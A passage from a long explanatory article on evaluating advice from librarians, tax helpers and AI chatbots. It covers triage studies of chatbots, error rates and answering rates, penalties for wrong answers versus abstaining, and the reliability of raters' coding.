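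Adding the 19 brief replies to the 28 wrong answers and reporting 47 cases of false advice would overstate the count. TIGTA groups incomplete replies with inaccurate ones, but a greeter who only said "make an appointment" gave no false tax advice. The 28 wrong answers came from visits in which staff sat down with the inspector.

### "Don't know" at the library desk

An adviser who doesn't know the answer can also fail by not referring the user anywhere. Tewell (2010), in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*, reviews a well-known example, a 1986 study by Hernon and McClure. They sent library science students, posing as ordinary users, to 26 US libraries that held government publications. The students asked 15 questions at each library, 390 in all, and staff answered 241 correctly (62%).

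Wrong information accounted for 64% of the failures. In another 20%, the librarian said "don't know" and ended the conversation, and in 15% the librarian claimed that the library had no source with the answer. Staff offered referrals in only 17% of all interactions.

| What went wrong | Approximate number | Code in a test of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | 95 | Confident error, unless the librarian gave a specific warning |
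| "Don't know", then nothing | 30 | Non-answer |
| "We have no source for that" | 22 | False statement about where to find help |

The claim that the library had no source was false, because Hernon and McClure had chosen questions that these libraries' own collections could answer. A user who believed it would stop searching a library that held the answer.

"Don't know" is honest and much better than wrong information, but it leaves the user no closer to an answer. Adding "try the government documents librarian upstairs" would make it a useful referral. Government documents librarians answered 65% of their questions correctly, against 59% for general reference librarians. The two groups got different questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a referral would have helped the user a lot after a "don't know", and much less if the librarian was about to give an answer anyway.

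The 17% figure may not be a fair measure of librarians' habits. Tewell points out that the students approached whoever they took to be the reference librarian, and may sometimes have asked support staff. For those employees, a referral to a librarian would have been the correct reply. The questions were also less routine than most that reference desks receive.

### Medical triage

In medicine, the most dangerous error is often a missing referral or one that isn't urgent enough. "See your doctor this week" is a referral, but it is also a confident error if the person is having a stroke.

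The best-known recent test is of ChatGPT Health, a feature that OpenAI launched on January 7, 2026 to give health guidance to the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Nature Medicine, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender, whether there were obstacles to care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 replies.

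In each reply, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide which recommendations were correct. Half of the 60 cases had one correct recommendation, and the other half had two acceptable ones.

In 33 of 64 replies to clear emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case by recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The published percentages also imply that about 45 of 128 replies (35%) recommended a doctor to people who could safely have stayed at home.

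The 51.6% comes from four of the 60 cases, which covered two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), all 128 replies were correct. One of the journal's reviewers also objected that the variants barely changed the recommendations, so the 960 replies weren't 960 separate tests. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health handled one kind of asthma case badly, but it gives little support to the broader claim that the tool misses half of all emergencies.

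ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to the US suicide and crisis line, which amounts to an automatic referral. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 cases of patients with suicidal thoughts, with 16 replies to each. The banner appeared in only four of the cases and was absent from all 160 replies to the other ten. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't identified a method than for patients who had, so it clearly didn't follow the severity of the case. Its absence doesn't prove that the patient received no referral, because the banner is separate from the written reply.

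### "Be seen today, and go to the emergency department if..."

Many medical referrals are conditional, which makes them hard to place on a four-point scale. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 cases to six general-purpose models, using only the basic variant of each. They changed the wording of the cases and the form of the answer, with these results on the four emergencies:

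| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The model judges scored every reply in the 50% as "within 24 to 48 hours". For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the typical reply told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if they were high or she couldn't check them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, and the scale had no level for "today".

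That reply is much safer than "see a doctor within 48 hours", because a patient with no meter or with high readings would go straight to the emergency department. A physician who reviewed a small sample of the replies considered the ones on these cases appropriate and safe. The physician also disagreed with the original key, which listed the asthma case as needing the emergency department immediately.

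The format can also distort the result in the other direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended it in all 25 free-text replies.

These results don't prove that the models were safe, because each format produced a new reply, and the advice itself may have changed as well as its score. But they do suggest a better answer key. Testers should write down the latest time by which the patient needs care, then judge whether someone who followed the reply, including its conditions, would get care by then. Replies that say "be seen today" and "within 48 hours" would no longer receive the same code.

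### Referrals that are too urgent

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 replies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 mistakes across all cases, 763 (97%) were too urgent. When a patient needed to be seen within a week, the chatbots chose the correct level only about 20% of the time.

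The chatbots also had to rate their confidence. They rated it "high" in all 23 missed emergencies, but also in almost every other reply, so the ratings were no use as a warning.

In a separate run, the researchers asked for a one-sentence recommendation without listing the four levels. They used a separate code for replies that recommended medical assessment without saying when. Other tests should also code these replies separately, because a patient in an emergency could follow such a reply exactly by booking the next free appointment.

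Testers also need to score referrals that are too urgent. If an adviser tells someone who can safely wait a week, "This is an emergency, go to the hospital now", the claim is false and would change what the person does. It is therefore a confident error, though usually a less harmful one than a missed emergency. "I can't rule out something serious from here, so get checked today" doesn't claim that there is an emergency, but it is a needless referral if the stated facts rule out anything serious.

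### A five-level scale for disclaimers and referrals

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, offer a ready-made way to code referrals. They sent 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, and gave each of the 908 replies one of five levels:

| Level | What the reply contains |
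|---|---|
| 1. No disclaimer | No advice to see a professional and no statement of the model's limits |
| 2. General disclaimer | A general statement that medical advice should come from professionals, or that the model isn't one |
| 3. Differentiated referral | Advice to see a professional if symptoms persist, worsen or change |
| 4. Explicit referral | Advice to see a professional |
| 5. Urgent referral | Advice to see a professional urgently |

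About 97% of the replies reached at least level 3. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions, and only 4 of the 160 replies to high-urgency questions fell below level 4.

The scale usefully separates a general disclaimer from a referral, and an ordinary referral from an urgent one. But a higher level isn't always better. For a mild cough, "see a doctor if it lasts more than three weeks" is probably better advice than "see a doctor", although it scores lower. The raters also recorded only the highest level in each reply, so a reply with a careful list of warning signs and a routine "talk to your doctor" at the end gets a 4, the same as one with only the routine line.

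Reis and colleagues didn't score whether the medical advice was correct. "That mole is harmless, but see your doctor" gets a 4 on their scale whether or not the mole is harmless. Testers can use the scale to describe the referral, but they need to judge separately whether the advice is correct.

The result can also depend almost entirely on how a disclaimer is defined. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that disclaimers in answers to medical questions fell from 26.3% in 2022, when they had only one model to test, to 0.97% in 2025. They counted only statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. They deliberately excluded "I suggest you consult your physician", which is a level 4 referral on the five-level scale. So one study could find that 2025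 models almost never include a disclaimer, and the other that they almost always include a referral, without contradiction.

### Prudence or evasion?

The case for routine referral is that an adviser working from a short message can easily miss something a professional would notice, and a needless appointment usually does less harm than a missed illness or a lost legal claim. Reis and colleagues consider a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard for a medical reply. They cite an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional, but also other work which found that disclaimers alone may have little effect.

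Which? found in its 2025 test that AI tools' legal answers often lacked a warning to seek professional advice, something its scoring rewarded. Asked about a builder who does a bad job or keeps a deposit, Gemini suggested withholding money, which Which? advises against because it could put the customer in breach of contract. Gemini also didn't tell the user to get legal advice before going to the small claims court. (Google says that Gemini recommends qualified professionals on sensitive topics such as law.)

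The missing referral was the lesser fault. By the time the customer was considering court, she might already have withheld the money. A referral would have protected her only if it had accompanied the suggestion to withhold payment and made clear that she should get advice first.

The case against routine referral is that it leaves the user with the work and expense of getting an answer. Many people ask a chatbot or visit a free tax office because they can't easily get to a professional. An adviser can also avoid being caught in a mistake by referring every question, much as it can by hedging every answer. And if every reply ends with "see a doctor", patients can't tell which of them need to go.

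The results from Reis and colleagues give some support to this last worry. Their published counts imply that at least 57% of replies to low-urgency questions contained an explicit or urgent referral, even though the raters thought online advice was enough at first. For high-urgency questions, the figure was about 98%. A referral was therefore a fairly weak sign that the patient needed one. Urgent wording was more informative, appearing in about 5% of replies to low-urgency questions and 33% of replies to the other questions.

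Scoring should also consider how much effort a referral takes to follow. A link to an official website takes seconds to use, so there is little reason to object to one in an answer about voting deadlines. States United's *AI and Elections* examined 402 replies to voters' questions from ChatGPT and Google's AI in early 2026, and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website inconsistently. States United treats a missing referral as a gap even when the answer is accurate. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT's voting answers now include links to official sources. A missing link makes a correct answer harder to check but doesn't make it false.

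Routine referral is prudent when it takes little time or money to follow or when the adviser can't settle the question, and evasive when it replaces an answer the adviser could have given. As with requests for missing facts, testers can tell the two apart only by asking both questions that need a professional and questions that don't. An adviser who responds to 95% of each kind with a referral is using a standard line, even if each referral looks responsible on its own.

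## Turning categories into an error rate or a score

Once testers have put every reply in a category, they can measure how often the adviser was wrong in two ways. The error rate per question is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions asked. The error rate per answer divides the same number by only those questions the adviser tried to answer. The answering rate, which is the share of questions the adviser tried to answer, connects the two:

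$$\text{errors per question} = \text{answering rate} \times \text{errors per answer}$$

### Rates that move in opposite directions

In the earlier experiment by Sadi and colleagues, errors per question fell and errors per answer rose when the questions lacked their subject. The table adds the answering rate and both error rates for unhedged wrong answers alone, calculated from the published percentages. (As before, "unhedged" includes answers with a mild "likely".)

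| | Full question | Reduced question |
|---|---|---|
| Answering rate | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Wrong, per question | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Wrong, per answer | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong and unhedged, per question | 30% | 25% |
| Wrong and unhedged, per answer | 30% | 38% |

The answering rate fell by about a third and errors per answer rose by about a third, so errors per question fell by about a ninth (2/3 × 4/3 = 8/9).

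Someone deciding whether to phone a help line needs the error rate per question, which is her chance of getting false advice if she calls. Once she has an answer, she needs the error rate per answer, because calls where the adviser declined to answer no longer matter to her.

Neither rate means much without the answering rate. An adviser who correctly answers the five easiest of 100 questions and declines the rest has an error rate of zero on both measures. Sadi and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the answering rate, which they call coverage, beside the error rate.

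Testers also have to define what counts as trying to answer. A sensible rule is to count any reply that contains advice on the user's question, including a hedged or conditional answer, an unsupported guess, or a false answer that ends with "see an accountant". A reply that only asks for facts or only refers the user elsewhere doesn't count. If testers treated requests for facts as wrong answers, the models' error rate on the reduced questions would be 68%, about double the real rate.

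Some AI evaluations use a third denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all replies that weren't fully correct. The table shows how much the choice of denominator matters for two older OpenAI models. Its results come from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows can be calculated from the first three.

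| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, per answer | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong, as a share of replies that weren't correct | 25% | 97% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The third denominator helps measure what an adviser does when it doesn't know the answer, but it is a poor measure of how often users get false advice. An adviser with 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no refusals has a hallucination rate of 100%. One with 10 right answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 refusals has a rate of 50%, but gives false advice four and a half times as often.

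### The Milner Library scale

Instead of calculating a rate, testers can give each category a number of points. In April 1989, 20 students put questions to 19 librarians at the Milner Library of Illinois State University, 190 in all. Elzy, Nourie and colleagues (1991), in *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library*, scored the replies from 0 to 15:

| Points | What the student got | Replies |
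|---|---|---|
| 15 | A complete and correct answer | 58 |
| 11–14 | Directions to one or more sources, at least one of which had the answer | 50 |
| 10 | A referral to a specific person or source that provided the answer | 3 |
| 9 | A partial answer | 7 |
| 8 | An appropriate referral to the card catalog or another floor | 10 |
| 5 | No answer and no suggestion of where else to look | 18 |
| 3 | An inappropriate referral | 10 |
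| 2 | Inappropriate sources | 16 |
| 0 | An incorrect answer | 10 |
| – | No valid score | 8 |

If 10 points is good enough, the library did acceptably on 58% of the questions. Elzy and colleagues point out that this rises to 64% if a referral to the catalog or another floor is acceptable, and to 67% if a partial answer is too. Only 30.5% of students were simply given the full answer. The percentages include the eight unscored replies in the denominator, and without them the 58% to 67% range would be 61% to 70%.

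The average score was 10.15. A librarian who referred every student to someone with the answer would average 10, but so would one who gave two perfect answers and one false one. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether a third of the students left with false information or none did.

Elzy and colleagues scored wrong answers as zero to avoid complications in processing the data, so they had to give 5 points for failing to answer and 3 for a bad referral. They acknowledge that a more logical scale would give zero for no answer and negative scores for bad referrals and wrong answers.

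However, the minus sign by itself would not change any librarian's rank. Subtracting 5 from every score gives 0 for no answer, −2 for a bad referral and −5 for a wrong answer, exactly as they suggest, but leaves the ranking the same. The size of the gaps between scores matters instead. A right answer is 10 points better than no answer, while a wrong one is only 5 points worse. A librarian trying to maximize her score should therefore guess whenever she has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, unless she can make a good referral. This threshold is very low for a test of false advice.

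### How large should the penalty be?

To set that bar deliberately, testers can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining, and a penalty of $L$ points for a wrong answer. If the adviser's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

$$p - L(1-p) = p(1+L) - L$$

Declining scores zero, so answering pays only if this is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer ($L$) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
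|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0% |
| 0.5 (the Milner scale, for a guess against no answer) | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason language models make things up, because most of the popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for declining to answer, and developers choose between models partly on benchmark scores.

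The same rule can be written with different point values. Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $L/(1+L)$ for declining produces the same rankings. So does the version in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), where, at a threshold of 85%, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores -0.85 and declining scores 0.

Some scores contain a penalty that is harder to see. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, uses an F-score that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that are correct. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ questions left unanswered,

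$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

Guessing on a question raises a model's expected F-score whenever its chance of being right, $p$, is greater than $F/2$, where $F$ is the model's score if it leaves that question unanswered. This threshold is lower than the 50% the paper warns about. A model scoring 0.6 gains from any guess with more than a 30% chance of being right, and one scoring 0.2 gains from any guess with more than a 10% chance, so the F-score is most lenient toward guessing by the weakest models.

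For a test of advice, $L$ should reflect the harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right one does. Suppose a right answer saves the home seller a $200 visit to an accountant. In the earlier example about the distance to her new job, wrongly telling her that she owed nothing would cost her $1,500, so $L$ would be 7.5 and the adviser should be at least 88% sure. Wrongly telling her to pay would cost $6,000, which raises $L$ to 30 and the threshold to 97%. A single penalty can't fit both mistakes, let alone every question in a test. Testers could set a penalty for each question, but they would have to defend dozens of guesses about harm, so it is probably better to use a few round values and show the results for each.

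### Do models follow a stated penalty?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed including the penalty in the question. They would tell the model that a mistake loses 3 points and that it should answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident. (The 2025 version misprints this penalty as 2.) India's JEE exam works this way, as the American SAT once did. The argument for stating the penalty is partly about fairness, because an adviser that isn't told the penalty can't adjust its caution to it.

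The 2026 version tested the idea on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by declining every question.

A stated scoring rule can still change behavior greatly. Without one, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions. When told that declining would earn nothing, it declined 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. An adviser's error rate therefore depends on its instructions, and testers should publish those instructions with the rate.

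Most of the other evidence suggests that having an option to abstain affects models' answers more than the size of the penalty does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) tested 12 versions of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

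Low confidence could explain such flat results, because a model that is less than 50% sure of nearly everything should decline at every threshold. It doesn't explain why, without the extra line, the models declined 5.5 points *less* often at the higher threshold. If their confidence in each answer stayed the same, raising the threshold shouldn't have made them decline less. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that probability with the threshold, but they still barely took the threshold into account.

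These were small models, and Moon's additional tests went up only to 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current frontier models. But earlier experiments had similar results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) stated a range of penalties in the prompt and, by Moon's account, found that models declined to answer about as often whatever the penalty. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed, and Moon reports that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. That was a weak test of penalties because a right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost at most 2, so a model that hadn't detected that the correct option was missing would have been right to guess whenever its confidence was above 33%.

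Moon enforced a threshold from outside the model by estimating each answer's chance of being right and keeping only answers above the threshold. The estimates came from the model's own judgment of each answer, corrected using questions with known answers. The share of questions answered fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. But when the correction came from an easier set of questions, the result at a threshold of 75% was worse than refusing everything.

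A blind test of advice can't really state the penalty, because a user who says that a wrong answer will lose 3 points is obviously not an ordinary taxpayer. Kalai and colleagues accept that real users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be. The alternative is to apply the penalty afterwards, as *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does for systems that look up documents before answering. It uses a penalty of 4 without telling the systems, to measure how they behave by default. The result fairly describes the advice people get, but it doesn't show whether an adviser can be more careful when asked.

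### Two advisers and 100 questions

Suppose two advisers each get 100 questions:

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 55 |
| Wrong | 25 | 15 |
| Appropriate requests or referrals | 5 | 30 |
| Errors per question | 25% | 15% |
| Errors per answer | 26% | 21% |
| Score at $L = 1$ | 45 | 40 |
| Score at $L = 1.5$ | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Score at $L = 3$ | −5 | 10 |

B has the lower error rate on both measures, but A scores higher if a wrong answer cancels out only one right one. They tie at $L = 1.5$, because A has 15 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. In effect, A answered 25 extra questions and got 60% of them right, which is the break-even accuracy when $L$ is 1.5. A is arguably the better adviser for trivia, but B is clearly better for tax or medicine, where a wrong answer usually does much more harm than a right one does good.

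But 100 questions are too few to establish either lead. If the advisers had answered separate random samples, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 11 points at $L = 1$ and 22 points at $L = 3$, compared with gaps of 5 and 15. The gap at $L = 3$ would need roughly 860 questions per adviser to reach two standard errors. Large penalties make scores noisier because a few wrong answers can change the total substantially. Asking both advisers the same questions usually reduces the standard error of the gap.

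Giving requests and referrals zero points is also a harsh choice, because it scores a good question the same as a non-answer. If each appropriate request or referral earned 0.2 points, the advisers would tie at $L = 1$, and with any more credit B would lead. The Milner scale, which gives 10 points out of 15 for a good referral, puts B ahead by 11.25 to 11.00 even though it penalizes errors only mildly. If testers continue the conversation after a request, they can score the final advice instead, which mostly removes the problem.

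### A smaller penalty for hedged errors

So far every wrong answer has received the same penalty, but a hedged error should be penalized less than a confident one because it comes with a warning. The next table halves the penalty for hedged errors and varies how many of each adviser's wrong answers are hedged.

| Hedged errors | Scores at $L = 1$ (A, B) | Scores at $L = 3$ (A, B) | Tie at |
|---|---|---|---|
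| None | 45, 40 | −5, 10 | $L = 1.5$ |
| 5 of A's 25, 3 of B's 15 | 47.5, 41.5 | 2.5, 14.5 | $L ≈ 1.7$ |
| 15 of A's 25, 3 of B's 15 | 52.5, 41.5 | 17.5, 14.5 | $L = 3.75$ |
| 5 of A's 25, 10 of B's 15 | 47.5, 45 | 2.5, 25 | $L = 1.2$ |

If both advisers hedge a fifth of their errors, the smaller penalty hardly affects the comparison. It matters when one adviser's hedges fall on its errors much more often than the other's do. In the third row, A overtakes B at $L = 3$ without getting any more questions right. That seems reasonable if the hedges are real warnings, but the ranking then depends on how raters classify about ten replies.

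Halving the penalty is a guess. The discount should reflect the share of people a specific warning saves from a mistake, and the experiments on hedges described earlier don't show what that share is. Testers who use a discount should also report the scores without it.

The discount also creates an incentive to hedge everything. If a hedged right answer still earns a full point, then hedging costs the adviser nothing when it is right and saves half the penalty when it is wrong. The fix is a small deduction for needless hedges. Suppose $L$ is 3, a hedged error costs 1.5 points, and a needlessly hedged right answer earns 0.8. On a question that the stated facts settle, the adviser's expected scores are:

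- Plain answer: $4p - 3$
- Hedged answer: $2.3p - 1.5$
- Declining: $0$

The best policy is then to answer plainly when at least 88% sure, hedge between 65% and 88%, and decline below 65%. A careful adviser does roughly the same. The deduction should apply only to a score, not to the error rate.

### One score or a table?

The case for a single score is that people have to choose between advisers, and most of them won't study a table with eight categories. If testers don't provide a score, readers and journalists will probably use accuracy, which is a score with no penalty for false advice. Choosing a penalty at least forces testers to say how bad they think false advice is.

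The drawback of this score is that very different advisers can get the same one. At $L = 1$, adviser A's 45 points could also come from an adviser with 45 right answers, no wrong ones and 55 refusals. Jackson and colleagues use the same penalty and point out that a model refusing every question would have ranked fourth out of the 36 they tested. None of those models came close to doing so, but the example shows how little we can tell from a middling score about what users received.

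Rankings can also change completely with the measure. On the current leaderboard for a revised set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, three different models are in first place:

| Measure | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Net score (right minus wrong, per 100 questions) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

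Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. No single ranking can suit every user, because the order depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Claude comes out ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, and Gemini does if it is more.

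A score that combines more measures is harder to interpret. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the broader Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. A reader who sees only the total can't tell whether a model improved by answering more questions correctly or by making up fewer answers. Which? also mixed accuracy with clarity and other qualities in its overall scores, so they have the same drawback.

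The case for the table is stronger, because readers can calculate any of these scores from the counts but can't recover the counts from a score. The table also made it clear that the IRS's accuracy rates of 66%, 75% and 39% described the same visits. Testers should publish the number of replies in each category, both error rates for confident errors and for all errors, and the answering rate. If they also want a score, they should give it at several penalties, such as 1, 3 and 9, and choose those values before they see any results. Otherwise someone could pick the penalty that favours the adviser they prefer, 1 for A or 3 for B.

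## How reliably the categories can be assigned

A count of 15 confident errors means little if another rater would have found 8 or 25. Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret a reply differently or because they notice different parts of it first. A rater who first notices a good follow-up question may code the reply as a request for missing facts and overlook the false advice above it.

### A fixed order

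Raters can avoid some of these disagreements by taking the same steps in the same order:

1. Look up the kind of question in the answer key, before reading the reply.
2. Write down the advice that the reply commits to, without its hedges. Include each branch of a conditional answer and any claim built into a question. If there is no advice, go to step 5.
3. Compare the advice with the key, and decide whether any false part would change what the user does.
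4. Find every qualification and note which claim it refers to.
5. Check whether any request is for a deciding fact and whether any referral is appropriate.
6. Assign one category. If the reply contains false advice that would change what the user does, it is a confident or hedged error, whatever else it contains. Otherwise, use the earlier table of verdicts.

Two replies are hard to categorize. In the first, the home seller has asked only the short question, and the adviser says, "Yes, you'll owe tax, because you weren't there for two years. How far is the new job from the house, compared with the old one?" In the second, she has given all her facts, and the adviser says, "I have no information about tax law. You owe nothing, because you moved for work and your gain is under your $125,000 limit."

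| Step | False answer, then a good question | Correct answer under a false disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Kind of question | Deciding fact missing | All deciding facts given |
| 2. Advice | She owes tax | She owes nothing |
| 3. Is it true? | No, and she would pay tax she doesn't owe | Yes |
| 4. Qualification | None | General disclaimer, tied to no claim |
| 5. Request or referral | Asks for a deciding fact | None |
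| 6. Category | Confident error | Correct answer |
| Record separately | Unsupported guess, good request | False disclaimer |

The first verdict is more debatable. The adviser asks the right question and may well correct the mistake once she answers. But the adviser doesn't tell her that the distance could turn the "yes" into a "no", so she could easily leave and pay. If the adviser had added "because that could change the answer", the reply would be a hedged error.

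The disclaimer in the second reply is false, since the adviser goes on to apply tax law correctly. But it describes the adviser, and the advice that the person asking would act on is true. If the adviser had said "Only an accountant can legally tell you whether you owe tax", the rater should record that in step 2 as a false claim about the rules.

### What Cohen's κ measures

To check the coding, testers usually have two raters code the same replies and calculate Cohen's kappa (κ), which adjusts their agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the share of replies on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category, then

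$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.6. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, two raters agreed on the correctness of 92.5% of 120 replies, with a κ of 0.853. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 49% agreement, so the raters achieved 43.5 of the 51 percentage points available above chance.

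The adjustment matters most for rare categories. Suppose two raters each code 5 of 100 replies as hedged errors, but only 2 replies are on both lists. The raters agree on 94% of all replies, mostly because neither chose the other 92. But κ is only 0.37, which better reflects their poor agreement on hedged errors.

If no annotator uses a category, κ can't be calculated for it. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two annotators coded refusals by language models and found no hedges in 77 replies. They agreed completely, but the formula gives zero divided by zero. Their agreement doesn't show that they would recognize a hedge.

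Models given the same instructions can also disagree badly. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models coded health answers under the headings "Manage", "Visit" and "Resource". Agreement between them (κ) averaged 0.118 and never reached 0.5. Llama coded nearly every answer as meeting the criteria for "Manage" and "Visit", while Olmo and Qwen were generally stricter.

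### What went wrong in the Sadi study

The two raters in the Sadi study each scored about half of the 5,620 replies, with 600 scored by both. Of the 5,620, 1,420 were factual replies and the rest came from opinion questions and other tests.

The two raters' κ for expressed certainty was at first only 0.498. They re-read the definitions and re-scored that column once, as their protocol allowed, and κ rose to 1.0 on 359 replies. The definitions were evidently workable once both raters followed them, but the second score is weak evidence that new raters would agree, because these two had already seen the replies. The definitions also rely largely on marker words such as "might" and "definitely". Raters can agree much more easily on whether a reply contains "might" than on whether "might" warns the user about the false claim, which step 4 requires them to judge.

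The problem with correctness was more serious, and κ did not reflect it. Under the rubric, raters should have coded a reply as "abstained" if it only asked for clarification. Both raters instead marked most such replies incorrect and a few correct. The overlap contained 19 of these replies, and both raters marked all 19 incorrect. So at least 19 of the 111 replies on which they agreed were shared mistakes.

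Sadi and colleagues found the problem by checking the labels against the rubric. They reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained clarification or refusal language and recoded 247 as abstentions, including 238 replies to reduced questions. Replies that also offered an answer kept their labels.

The final data contain 251 abstentions, made up of the 247 recoded replies and four blank ones. Before the audit, the raters had apparently not coded any written reply as an abstention. Counting how often they had used each category would have exposed this, and Sadi and colleagues now recommend that check. An earlier release of the study had reported figures from the uncorrected labels.

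Disagreement between the raters affected the error rate far less than their shared mistake would have. Using the second rater's labels for the answers both raters labelled changes the error rate per answer on reduced questions from 52.0% to 50.7%. The shared mistake would have raised it to the 68% calculated earlier.

The audit also has weaknesses. It covered only replies with certain kinds of wording, and an AI assistant helped flag the candidates. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which discusses labeling in education research, cites evidence that seeing a model's suggested labels can make people less accurate when the model is wrong. Coding each reply before seeing the suggestion is safer. But Sadi and colleagues published every recoded reply with its original label, so anyone can check their decisions.

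### When experts disagree

Experts disagree on some cases even when they have written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) covers 29,511 cases from a benchmark of health conversations, in which physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The rate was 30.0% for criteria about seeking missing context, 25.8% for emergency referrals and 19.2% for hedging. Referrals and requests for context therefore seem somewhat harder to judge than hedges.

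Raters can disagree partly because they are using different versions of a criterion, which training can't fix. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes two versions of a HealthBench criterion for cases that may or may not be emergencies. One requires the model to ask about missing risk factors before deciding. The other also accepts a reply that sets out what to do in each case. "Go to the emergency department if you have chest pain, otherwise see your doctor this week" fails the first version and could pass the second.

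In the same benchmark, the physicians reached no majority on the category for 29 of 482 conversations about emergency referral (6%), and the researchers excluded these from their analysis. Excluding them makes sense when comparing models on settled cases, but in a test of advice it would remove the borderline replies that most need explaining, so testers should report them separately.

### How accurate are model judges?

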